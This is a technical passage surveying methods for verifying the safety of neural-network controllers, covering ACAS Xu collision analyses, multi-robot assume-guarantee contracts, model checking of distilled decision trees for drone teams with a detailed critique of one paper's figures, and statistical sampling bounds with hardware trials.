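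To see what goes wrong, suppose the robot from the first example chooses a new speed every half second while the obstacle stands still, so the next gap is g′ = g − 0.5v. The starting gap is between 1 and 2 metres. Suppose also that the program has the exact range of speeds for each set of gaps but, like interval arithmetic, doesn't record which speed belongs to which gap.

| Step | True gaps (m) | Computed gaps (m) |
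|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 1 | 0 to 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.25 |

At step 2 the program combines the smallest gap with the highest speed, although the robot drives slowly when the gap is small. It then starts step 3 from this widened set and reports that a crash is possible when it isn't. Every step adds more error of this kind. Splitting the sets or keeping linear relations between gap and speed slows the growth of this error but takes more computation. Marzari and colleagues call this trade-off the main limit on such methods.

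An inductive invariant avoids the long calculation. It is a set of states that contains all the starting states and that the system cannot leave in one step. For the robot, gaps from 0 to 2 metres form such a set. In each step, the robot halves a gap of at most one metre and shortens a larger gap by half a metre, so the next gap is between 0 and 1.5 metres. Checking this step proves that the robot never drives into the obstacle, however long it runs. The winning region of a shield works in the same way. Finding such a set is the hard part for a complicated system.

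### The collisions that the local proofs missed

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) combines bounds on network outputs with a reachability analysis of the aircraft. It proves safety for simpler networks inspired by the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, as long as the aircraft's motion stays within assumed bounds. Unsafe encounters could occur under looser bounds.

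Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the original 45 networks over their full operating range. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They also rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. This leaves finitely many possible inputs, so a network behaves like a lookup table and the program only has to run it.

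Their search works backwards from collisions. The program divides all near-collision states into 1,267,200 pieces and computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It keeps only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision, then repeats the step from those. If no earlier states remain for any piece, the rounded system is safe. If the program gets back to a state in which the aircraft are still out of range of each other, it has found a complete route to a collision.

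It found one in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed such routes on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft again came within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it when the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the networks' advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

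Random simulation rarely finds these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but all 150 million encounters produced only about seven when the aircraft were approaching each other's altitude. The backward search also found collisions at speeds far outside the range where the simulations had found any.

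Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes after limiting the network-controlled aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that rounding replaces the real system with a surrogate. The objection is correct if the aircraft flies with the original networks, as Bak and Tran point out, but not if engineers install the rounding step on the aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest that installing it could make certification easier.

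Teuber and colleagues use an invariant instead. They start from a set of manoeuvres that other researchers had proved safe for unlimited time, then check whether the network ever outputs a manoeuvre outside that set. This check only has to consider one step at a time. If the network always stays within the set, the safety proof also applies to it. They tested this on networks with 270 ReLUs that advise pilots to climb or descend, for cases where the intruding aircraft is in level flight.

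The networks were safe when the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend". For each of the other six types of previous advice, the program found unsafe regions, with as many as 49,428 for one type. In one example, a network's advice changes from climb to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found failures even after the two types of advice that had been safe. The analysis leaves out "clear of conflict" advice. Each case took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours.

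### When every robot passes and the team fails

In all these encounters, only one aircraft uses a network to choose its actions, while the intruder follows a fixed or bounded path. In a multi-robot team, however, each robot's network reacts to what the others do.

Marzari and colleagues count a cooperative team as in violation if at least one agent's network outputs something in Y for some observation and reachable memory state. Engineers can therefore check each network separately and in parallel, and the team passes if every agent passes. Marzari and colleagues then ask when passing these checks is enough to make the team safe.

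In the corridor, the two robots can collide even if their sensors are perfect and a verifier has proved that neither ever drives into an occupied cell. If A is in cell 4 and B is in cell 6, facing each other, both detect that cell 5 is empty, drive forward and collide there. Both proofs are still correct, because cell 5 was empty when each robot's network output "forward". The collision results from the combination of two outputs, so no set Y of forbidden outputs for one robot can describe it. Forbidding "forward" whenever the next cell is empty would prevent the collision, but then neither robot could move.

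Separate checks are sufficient when the local properties, together with the assumptions about the environment, logically imply the team property. In the corridor, a right-of-way rule achieves this:

- A robot moves east, or into the alcove, only if the place it enters is empty.
- A robot moves west only if the next cell and the one beyond it are both empty.
- A robot leaves the alcove only if cells 4, 5 and 6 are all empty.

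Two robots can now collide only by entering the same empty cell at once. If they come from opposite sides, the one moving west must have seen the other two cells away, so the second rule forbids its move. If one comes from the alcove, the other must have been in cell 4 or 6, so the third rule forbids it from leaving the alcove. The robots also can't swap places, because each would have to enter an occupied cell. Each rule concerns the inputs and outputs of one network, so a step-wise verifier can check it. A person or a theorem prover needs to make the remaining argument only once, and it stays valid after engineers retrain a network, provided the new network passes the same checks.

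The argument depends on both robots deciding at the same moment from correct information. With the sensor that misses a robot one time in a hundred, B may see an empty cell where A is standing, and the guarantee then fails. The rules also don't ensure that either robot reaches its destination.

### Checking the whole team at once

Engineers who have no suitable local rules can analyse the networks together. They treat the joint state of the corridor as one input, compute each robot's observation from it, and feed that observation to the robot's network. Y can then contain the pair of actions "A and B both enter cell 5", and a verifier would immediately find the state with the robots in cells 4 and 6. The shared input is essential because it keeps the verifier from combining observations that could never occur together. However, five networks with 300 ReLUs each form one network with 1,500,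 which raises the number of possible cases from 2³⁰⁰ to 2¹⁵⁰⁰.

Policies with memory must be verified across time steps. A program can do this by unrolling a recurrent network into an ordinary network with one copy per step. If each of two robots has a recurrent network with 50 ReLUs, unrolling a 50-step episode produces a network with 5,000 ReLUs.

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify systems of several agents with memory and partial observation against properties in linear temporal logic. They report that Akintunde and colleagues had earlier verified teams of networks without memory and, separately, single agents with recurrent networks, but in both cases only for properties with a time limit.

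In the new framework, the program starts from the possible initial states of the environment and of every agent's memory and tracks how they evolve together. This helps to avoid the false alarms that step-wise checks can raise when they include unreachable memory states. A fast method, bound propagation through time, computes outer bounds that can still include some impossible states. A slower method, based on mixed-integer linear programming, is exact. It represents each ReLU by linear constraints and a binary variable for whether the node is active. The program uses the fast bounds to fix many of these variables in advance.

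Hosseini and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a property with a time limit holds, at least for systems described by piecewise-linear constraints, such as ReLU networks in a suitable environment. Without a time limit the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case, so they offer procedures that succeed on some cases. One searches for an inductive invariant, which proves safety for all time, and another for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state and can then repeat forever. In the corridor, two robots that wait face to face with unchanged memories form a lasso one step long, which disproves the claim that both eventually arrive.

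The experiments used simulated single-agent and multi-agent tasks from the standard libraries Gymnasium and PettingZoo. The framework was faster than earlier methods on every time-limited problem compared, by up to a factor of ten. It also verified properties without a time limit, which no earlier method had done for such teams.

The framework, like the game used to compute a shield, assigns no probabilities to what the environment does. A successful proof therefore covers every modelled event, however rare, but the framework can't prove probabilistic claims, such as that collisions happen in fewer than 1% of episodes.

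### Contracts between robots

Assume-guarantee contracts let a verifier analyse one robot's network at a time instead of the whole team at once. The right-of-way rule required nothing of the other robot, but often a guarantee about one robot holds only if another robot meets a guarantee of its own. For example, robot A may be able to stop in time only if robot B approaches slowly. The contract for A then states that if B stays below 0.5 m/s, A never touches B. If a verifier proves this for A's network and separately proves that B stays below the limit whatever A does, the two results together rule out A driving into B.

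The reasoning becomes dangerous when the assumptions form a circle. Suppose both policies learned to match the speed of other robots, and a verifier proves two contracts:

- If B always stays below the limit, A always stays below the limit.
- If A always stays below the limit, B always stays below the limit.

Both contracts remain true even if both robots exceed the speed limit from the first step, because neither contract's assumption is met. The proofs therefore do not guarantee that the robots drive slowly.

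Adding time to the contracts solves this for safety properties. Under the new contract, A stays below the limit at step t + 1 if B has stayed below it at every step up to t. B has the corresponding contract, and both robots start below the limit. It follows by induction over time that neither robot ever breaks the limit. Before any first violation, the other robot would have stayed below the limit at every step, so the violating robot's contract rules the violation out.

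The same step does not work for liveness properties. If robot A is guaranteed to move after robot B has moved, and B is guaranteed to move after A has moved, both guarantees hold even if neither robot ever moves. At least one robot must be guaranteed to move without waiting for the other.

Published applications to learned policies are small. The certified contracts of Adalat and colleagues covered at most three learning agents. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to policies that run one after another. From every state that meets its entry conditions, each policy must reach a state that meets its exit conditions within a time limit, with at least a stated probability. If any of one policy's exit states is a valid entry state for another policy, all of them must be, so no handover can leave the next policy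 in a state it wasn't trained for.

In Neary and colleagues' main example, an agent crosses a labyrinth with lava in some rooms and must reach the goal with probability at least 95%. On a route through five rooms, a success rate of 99% per room would be enough, since 0.99⁵ is about 95.1%, but 98% would give only 90.4%. If a policy falls short, the method recalculates the success rates the other policies must achieve or chooses a different route. They estimate each policy's success rate by sampling, so the contracts rest on statistics rather than proofs about the weights. Only one policy acts at a time in their model, so it can't represent two robots entering the same cell.

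Contracts for robots that act simultaneously would also have to hold when messages are faulty or teammates break down. Yiannis Kantaros leads a US National Science Foundation project on this problem from 2024 to 2027. In the project's abstract on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems, he describes theoretical guarantees for multi-agent policies under such conditions as an open problem.

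## Model checking a simplified copy of the policy

To show that a team collides in fewer than 1% of episodes, engineers need a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM, which works on a finite list of states with a probability for every transition. Because a neural network isn't in that form, engineers can either run it in every state the team can reach and record what it does, or train a simpler policy to imitate it and check that policy instead.

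### Running the network in every reachable state

In the corridor, a program would start from positions (1, 10) and run both robots' policies there. Under the cautious policy, both robots drive forward, so the program adds (2, 9), then (3, 8), (4, 7) and (5, 6). There the robots face each other. With probability 0.99² = 98.01%, both sensors work and neither robot moves. Otherwise at least one robot drives into the other. The program has now found every reachable state, which are five of the 121 joint positions and a crash. The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no remaining choices. A model checker can use it to compute the crash probability of about 60% derived earlier.

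*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that automates this procedure for a single agent. The engineer supplies a model of the task in PRISM's input language, a trained network and a requirement in PCTL. The tool builds the Markov chain and passes it to Storm, another probabilistic model checker. Because the tool runs the network exactly as trained, it introduces no copying error. But the result depends on the engineer's model of the task, and the tool doesn't check that this model matches the simulator in which the agent learned.

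Leaving out actions that the policy never chooses can shrink the model considerably. In a taxi task, it cut the number of states from 8,576 to 252. The saving was smaller in a task where an agent avoids two obstacles on a slippery 10 × 10 grid. The full model had 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The chain for the trained policy still had a million states, but only 29 million transitions. Building it took 52 minutes and checking it took four. On a 12 × 12 grid, the chain had about three million states and the check failed.

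COOL-MC can also simplify a policy without losing the guarantee. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. The tool merges the three levels and permits every action the network would choose at any of them. Storm then computes the lowest and highest probability of running out of fuel over the permitted choices. The original network's probability must lie between these two values, because its actions are among those permitted.

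*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends the tool to teams whose members move one at a time. An extra variable in the model records whose turn it is, and the tool runs that agent's network. For three agents that collect coins on a 4 × 4 grid, the tool took 47 seconds to compute that the probability of a collision was 36%. Gross did not try to train good policies. The chain had 199 states, although three agents can occupy a 4 × 4 grid in 4,096 ways.

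In a task where each agent repeatedly chooses between two gambles, conventional model checking reached its limit at 23 agents and about 100 million states. The extension handled over 100 agents, but these had learned to behave so predictably that the chain for 100 of them had only 100 states. Checking a full battle between two players in a Pokémon game exceeded the 24-hour time limit.

A turn-based model can miss dangers that arise when robots move at the same time. If the corridor robots are in cells 4 and 6 and both move into cell 5 at once, they collide. If A moves first, B sees that cell 5 is occupied and waits, so the model misses the crash. The method also assumes that each agent observes the full state and always takes its most probable action, although Gross expects partial observation to be straightforward to add.

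Researchers still use the COOL-MC tool for single decision-makers. The paper *COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to maintaining a network of bridges, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to hospital treatment. The sepsis model is small enough to analyse in full, but larger environments have too many states for this.

### Replacing the network with a tree

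A decision tree is a policy written as a series of yes-or-no questions. In a tree for the corridor, the first question might be whether another robot is within two cells ahead. If not, the robot drives forward. If so, the next question is whether the robot is in cell 5, and the answer determines whether it sidesteps or waits. PRISM can handle these questions directly because they only involve comparing numbers.

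Engineers distill a network into a decision tree by recording the network's actions in many states and fitting a tree that reproduces as many of those actions as possible. Distillation fidelity is the share of sampled states in which the tree chooses the same action as the network.

Farooq and Iqbal build on VIPER, a 2018 method that extracts a tree from a single agent's policy, and on MAVIPER, a 2022 extension that distils a team's policies together. They add messages between agents and connect the trees to a model checker. They call the result the first end-to-end framework for verifying the safety of learned multi-agent communication policies. The claim to be first depends on the word "communication", since Gross had already model-checked learned teams that didn't exchange messages. Farooq and Iqbal describe COOL-MC as limited to single agents, overlooking Gross's extension of it to teams.

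Running the networks in every reachable state would still be impractical for their task, because five drones on a grid of 400 cells have 400⁵, or about ten trillion, possible starting arrangements.

The 2026 IEEE/RSJ International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS) accepted the paper. The figures below come from the June 2026 preprint, and the conference version may correct some of them.

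### From 50 features to 18 verdicts

The task is a simulation in which three, five or seven drones search a 20 × 20 grid for three stationary targets. At each step, each drone stays where it is or moves one cell, and it sends one of 128 messages to the drones within eight cells. An episode ends after 200 steps or when the team has captured all the targets. The team earns 10 points per target and another 100 for capturing all three. It loses one point per collision and 0.01 per step, so capturing one target makes up for ten collisions.

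The first of the method's four stages is to choose the features the trees can test. With only the 14 numbers each drone observes, such as its position and velocity, the trees matched the networks in 78.2% of decisions. Farooq and Iqbal therefore computed 50 features, including the distance to the nearest target, the number of drones in range and the messages received.

They then fitted a tree for each drone to 100,000 recorded decisions and measured fidelity on another 20,000. Fidelity was 98.2% for three drones, 97.9% for five and 96.8% for seven. The trees for five drones have about 1,800 branching points each, and each decision passes through at most 15 of them.

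In the third stage, a program translates the trees into PRISM's language. Each question has to use whole numbers that the model stores, so "is the target within 3.5 cells?" becomes "is the squared distance at most 12?" The drones' movements on the grid are deterministic, and the only randomness is in their starting positions and their occasional deviations from the tree. At each leaf (end point) of a tree, the model takes the tree's action with a probability equal to the share of held-out decisions in which the network agreed. Otherwise it picks another action at random. This imitates how often the network disagrees with the tree, but not which action the network would choose instead.

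In the last stage, PRISM checks the drones for collisions two at a time, because a joint model of the whole team would be too large. This gives ten pairs for five drones and 21 for seven. The drones in a pair also react to teammates outside it, which the model replaces with random processes. To estimate these processes, the researchers ran 1,000 more simulated episodes and sorted the situations into 48 types by region, number of neighbours and distance. They report a median of 87 samples for the types that occurred. With 87 samples, a move that has a 3% chance of occurring each time has a 7% chance of never appearing.

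For five drones, the model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The computed collision probability was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The two requirements it failed were on capturing all the targets within 200 steps (43.8%, when at least 50% was required) and dividing up roles (68.8%, when at least 75% was required). The computation took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five, and three hours and 46 minutes for seven.

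The type of message affected how well the trees copied the networks. The researchers trained two more teams that exchanged continuous messages, which had to be grouped into 128 clusters before PRISM could use them. These teams succeeded at the task almost as often as the others, but fidelity was only 86.3% and 84.7%, and their models met 14 and 13 requirements. The models may have met fewer requirements because the trees were poorer copies, rather than because the teams were less safe.

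Some of the published figures for run time and model size are inconsistent. The formula for the run time, 3.8 × N^2.9 minutes for N drones, gives about 404 minutes for five drones, not the published 52. Farooq and Iqbal also put the model of one pair at about 160,000 reachable states. That is 400 × 400, the number of ways to place two drones on the grid, but the model should also store messages, captured targets and a step counter that runs to 200. Because the moves are random, the drones could be almost anywhere at nearly every value of the counter, which would give tens of millions of states. Either PRISM checked a smaller model than the one described, or the 160,000 is a count of something else. The researchers promised to release their code and the full PRISM formulas, which could show which explanation is right.

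### From the tree back to the networks

Physical drones would run the networks, so the 0.3% is useful only if it also applies to the networks. Farooq and Iqbal state that if a tree's output differs from the network's in a share ε of decisions and an episode lasts H steps, the network's failure probability is at most the tree's failure probability plus H × ε.

A tree and a network that start in the same state and meet the same random events behave identically until they first disagree. The network can therefore fail where the tree succeeds only if they disagree at least once during the episode. The probability of this is at most the sum of the disagreement probabilities at each step, which is H × ε.

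With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the bound adds 4.2 to the tree's failure probability. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative, and the researchers call it vacuous. The 4.2 is the expected number of disagreements per drone in a full-length episode. If disagreements were independent, the tree and the network would disagree at least once in 98.6% of such episodes.

To keep the collision probability below 1%, the bound could add at most 0.7 percentage points to the computed 0.3%. The disagreement rate would then have to be at most 0.007/200 = 0.000035, or 0.0035%. At that rate, a sample of 20,000 decisions would contain fewer than one disagreement on average, compared with 420 at 2.1%.

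The bound should probably also account for the number of drones. It covers one tree and one network, but five drones make 1,000 decisions in 200 steps, and a different move by any of them can change what the others observe. The researchers measured fidelity for individual decisions, so the amount to add for N drones is N × H × ε, which is 21 for a team of five. The disagreement rate would then have to be below 0.0007%. The original formula would be enough if ε were the share of steps in which the tree and network disagree for at least one drone.

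The bound does not cover the random moves and simplified teammates in the model that PRISM checks, so it would be incomplete even if the tree copied the policy perfectly.

Where the disagreements happen may matter more than how many there are. The researchers found 68% of them in crowded areas, where a drone had at least three neighbours in communication range, and only 7% within two cells of another drone. They conclude that this is why the safety results match the networks so well. But the 7% is hard to interpret without knowing how often drones come that close. If 7% of all decisions are made at that distance, the tree is no more accurate near other drones than elsewhere.

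### Simulating the original networks

Because the bound gives no information, Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and compared six properties with the results for the trees:

| Property | Tree model | Networks | Difference (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
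| Separation kept | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

All six differences in the table are larger than the margins beside them, although the paper states that the differences for the safety properties are all within the 95% confidence intervals. Rounding could explain the small excess for collisions and boundary violations. The other four differences are too large for that, so the tree model and the networks behave differently.

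The networks did better than the tree model on all six properties, including the three safety properties. The tree model therefore understated the networks' safety on those three, which is better than overstating it. The method doesn't ensure this, however, and another team of agents could be less safe than its trees. The comparison also leaves out two of the five safety requirements, those on deadlock and staying connected.

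For collisions, the simulations are stronger evidence about the networks than the model checking is. A rate of 0.2% means about 20 of 10,000 episodes had a collision, so sampling alone shows that the rate in this simulator is well below 1%. The trees also let engineers trace the questions that lead to collision-prone decisions, and the researchers report that the relevant parts of a tree have only eight to 15 branching points.

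### Adding up the pairs

The probability that at least one pair in the team collides is at most the sum of the pairs' collision probabilities, a rule called the union bound. If ten pairs have an average collision probability of 0.03%, the team's collision probability is at most 0.3%. The bound holds even if collisions between different pairs are related. It can overestimate the risk because it counts an episode twice if two pairs collide in it.

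In practice, the overestimate was small. For three drones, the researchers could also check the joint model, which gave 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from the pairs. For seven drones, the pairs gave 0.41% and simulation gave 0.38%.

The union bound is reliable only if the probabilities for the pairs are. Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points over the 21 pairs among seven drones. Adding this to the seven-drone total of 0.41% gives 2.09%, more than twice the limit, although they write that the total with this error is "well below the 1% safety threshold". For five drones, the same calculation gives 0.3% plus 0.8 points, or 1.1%, which is also above the threshold.

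The 0.08 may be the wrong number to multiply, because the researchers report it as the change in the whole team's collision probability when they halved the data used to model teammates. An error of 0.08 percentage points would also be larger than any of their estimates for single pairs in the seven-drone team, which range from 0.008% to 0.042%. If the error applies to the whole team, the total for seven drones is only 0.49%. Neither total is a guaranteed limit, because the change observed in one test is not a worst case.

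The sum also grows quickly with the size of the team. For ten drones, the researchers multiply 45 pairs by 0.03% and get 1.35%, which they describe as "approaching" the 1% limit, though it is above the limit. At that rate, a team of eight drones could pass the check (28 pairs, 0.84%), but a team of nine could not (36 pairs, 1.08%), even if it were actually safe. To reduce the number of terms, the researchers suggest checking groups of nearby drones together.

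### Errors in the specification

A model checker answers only the question that the formula asks, and several of the 18 formulas don't ask the intended question.

Two of the requirements are that the team captures at least three targets with probability at least 70%, and that it captures all the targets within 200 steps with probability at least 50%. Since there are only three targets and Farooq and Iqbal evaluate every property over a 200-step episode, both formulas describe the same event. Yet they count the 70% requirement as met and the 50% requirement as failed, giving a probability of 43.8% for the latter. If 43.8% is correct, both requirements fail, and the model meets 15 requirements instead of 16. Both would also fail at 48.2%, the result from simulating the networks. Farooq and Iqbal also report a task success rate of 73.8% for the same policies, without explaining how success differs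 from capturing all the targets.

Two other requirements are almost impossible to fail. One is that every episode eventually ends, which is always true because the simulator stops after 200 steps. The other is meant to ensure that a teammate learns of a target after a drone finds it. Its formula is ◊(found ⇒ ◊ team_aware), where ⇒ means "implies". The first diamond only requires the part in brackets to be true at least once, and it is already true before anyone has found a target, because an implication is true whenever its condition is false. Replacing the first diamond with a box (□) would require a teammate to learn of every find.

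Like the first specification for the corridor, the collision formula counts only drones that occupy the same cell, so it misses drones that swap places. The separation requirement partly makes up for this, because drones must be one cell apart before they swap, and the paper's example of a minimum distance is two cells. In the tree model, the drones keep their separation throughout with probability 97.2%, so the probability of a swap or a same-cell collision is at most 2.8%, which isn't enough to show that it stays below 1%.

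The paper's statement that the drones start in uniformly random positions on the grid raises another problem. If the simulator placed five drones independently, two would share a cell at the start of about 2.5% of episodes, far more than the reported collision probability of 0.3%. The simulator must therefore avoid placing two drones in the same cell. Even then, some pair would start less than two cells apart in about 17% of episodes, so the probability of keeping their separation throughout an episode could not be as high as the reported 97.2%. Either the drones start further apart than the paper implies, or the minimum distance is shorter than in its example.

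The source of the 1% limit is also doubtful. Farooq and Iqbal cite advisory circular AC 90-48 from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, as requiring a probability of less than 1% that unmanned aircraft lose separation. The current edition, the FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), contains no such limit. It is non-mandatory advice for pilots on seeing and avoiding other aircraft, and the only advice in its paragraph on unmanned aircraft is to stay vigilant.

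The paper's reference list dates the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* to 1983. The FAA's online summary describes that edition as a warning to pilots about the hazards of midair collisions. The 2016 edition cancelled it. A 1% limit on losing separation would also contradict the paper's verdict. The tree model loses separation with probability 2.8% and passes only because the researchers set the limit for this property at 5%.

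### Towards conservative bounds

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that they verify an abstraction and do not claim provably conservative bounds. They tested one communication range and report no experiments with physical drones. They also tested only one distribution of starting positions, so their results don't cover drones that start in clusters or near the boundary. They point out that engineers can put a different starting distribution into the PRISM model without fitting new trees. But fidelity was measured on the original distribution, and clustered drones would spend more time in crowded areas, where most of the disagreements occurred.

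Real drones also move continuously. The researchers suggest dividing positions and velocities into small cells, which they estimate could multiply the number of states by 10 to 100. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues prove in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that no algorithm can always decide whether a system controlled by a decision tree is safe, even with the simplest dynamics. The question is decidable over a limited time, and bounded model checking can answer it if the system moves in discrete steps. Applying that method to a continuous system means dividing time into steps, which weakens the guarantee.

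Farooq and Iqbal propose obtaining conservative bounds with interval Markov chains, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The model checker computes the highest collision probability that these ranges allow. The researchers have not yet run this calculation, but they project that it would raise the computed probability for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8% and take two to three times as long. They also suggest assume-guarantee contracts between drones to get tighter results for larger teams.

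The projection looks optimistic. It assumes ranges 0.03 to 0.05 wide, based on 99% confidence intervals and a median of 87 samples per type of situation. With 87 samples, the interval is about 0.059 wide for a move that never occurred and almost 0.3 wide for a move that occurred half the time. The ranges also cover only the error from limited sampling, not the error from treating different situations as one type. A bound on the tree model would still not be a bound on the networks.

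## Statistical guarantees from simulation

A bound on a simplified copy may not hold for the original networks, so engineers can instead run the originals many times in the simulator and count the violations. Statistical model checking turns this count into an upper bound on the probability of a violation, at a stated confidence. Farooq and Iqbal's simulations of the original drone networks provide evidence of this kind. The method needs a simulator, a program that recognises a violation, and independent runs, but not the network's weights or a finite list of states.

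### How many runs are enough

In the earlier example, 299 collision-free runs supported a bound of 1% at 95% confidence. For any bound ε and confidence 1 − δ, the engineer chooses the number of independent runs, n, so that a system with a violation probability of ε would pass them all with probability at most δ:

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − ε) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

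n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 1% and a confidence of 99% (δ = 1%), the formula gives 4.605/0.01005 = 458.2, so the engineer needs 459 runs. The formula doesn't include the number of robots, so a team of ten needs as many runs as a single robot, although each run takes more computation.

The table shows what different bounds would permit in a fleet that runs 500 missions a day.

| Bound on violation probability | Clean runs needed at 99% confidence | Average violations the bound permits |
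|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | five a day |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | one every two days |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | one every 20 days |
| One in a million | about 4.6 million | one every five and a half years |

A fleet that only just met the 1% bound would have about 1,800 violations a year, and fewer than one day in 100 would pass without any. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of runs only from 459 to 688, while reducing ε to a tenth multiplies the number of runs by ten.

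The formula assumes that the engineer fixes the number of runs in advance and that none of them produces a violation. A test plan that allows one violation needs 662 runs for the same 1% bound. Repeating a failed test until it passes invalidates the result. A policy with a violation rate just over 1% has about a 1% chance of passing a single 459-run test, but about a 9% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

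Estimating a probability takes many more runs than showing that it is small. *RECREG* (2026) gives a formula, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), for the number of runs needed to estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. An estimate within one percentage point at 99% confidence therefore needs 26,492 runs. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies sampling bounds to teams with fixed strategies. It computes an interval for the probability that a requirement holds, and the test is inconclusive if the required probability falls inside that interval. The method can certify every agent's requirement at once by dividing δ among the requirements, provided the runs are new and independent.

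Many published policies fail a test of this kind. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) tested 25 pre-trained policies for four simulated walking robots, with ε and δ both set to 1%, and only six passed. The test checked only for unsafe states, such as falling over.

### Training on the failures

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, used failed tests to improve the policy and then tried the result on hardware. The study has two single-robot tasks, a cartpole (a cart on a rail that balances a pole) and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). The researchers trained neural networks with an evolution strategy instead of reinforcement learning. This method makes many copies of a network with small random changes to the weights, simulates complete runs with each copy, and moves the network's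 weights towards those of the copies that did better.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Use a linear approximation of the robot's motion to compute a simple controller and an ellipsoid of states. Within this region, a proof guarantees that the controller keeps the linear model within its limits.
2. Train a network on a small set of scenarios. Each scenario is a starting state from the region and a sequence of disturbances.
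3. Test the network on new random scenarios, with ε and δ both at 1%. A run is a counterexample if it breaks a safety limit or earns too little reward. If there are any counterexamples, add them to the training set, retrain, and start the test again from zero.
4. After a pass, stretch the region along one axis and repeat. If no policy passes on the larger region, go back to the last one that passed and try another axis.

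The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for the cartpole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. If these factors compare volumes, as the paper's stated objective suggests, the difference comes from the number of dimensions. In both cases the region grew by an average of about 57% along each axis, but the cartpole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve.

The 99% confidence applies to one test, but the loop may run many. If it tests ten unsafe policies, the chance that at least one passes could approach 10%. Engineers can keep the total risk within δ by using δ/2 for the first test, δ/4 for the second and so on. Each test then needs only about 69 more runs than the one before.

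For comparison, Curcio and colleagues trained four policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. One used plain SAC. Each of the others added a reward based on stability theory (Lyapunov), adjustable penalties for violations (Lagrangian), or a learned correction to the linear controller (residual). The table shows how often each policy violated a safety limit in simulation.

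| Policy | Cartpole, initial region | Cartpole, enlarged | Quadrotor, initial region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified policies (two per robot) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC-Lyapunov | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC-Residual | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

Each 0% is the rate in the sample, and the guarantee is only that the true rate is at most 1%. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of computing power. Training the verified policies took 1.5 to 32 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, while training the SAC policies took about four hours (cartpole) or ten hours (quadrotor) on one core.

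### The hardware trials

Curcio and colleagues ran the linear controller and two verified policies on each physical robot. One of the policies had trained with random noise in its observations and actions. The cartpole started from three positions, with and without a powerful fan blowing, and each trial lasted 20 seconds. All three controllers kept the pole close to upright. The noise-trained policy settled within two seconds in every condition, while the linear controller took more than 18 seconds in five of the six.

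The quadrotor flew between waypoints in an indoor cage. The three controllers had performed about equally well in the manufacturer's detailed simulator, over three runs each. On the physical drone, the linear controller failed when the fan was on, and both neural policies completed the course. The linear controller's proof applied to a linear model that left out the fan and some of the drone's dynamics.

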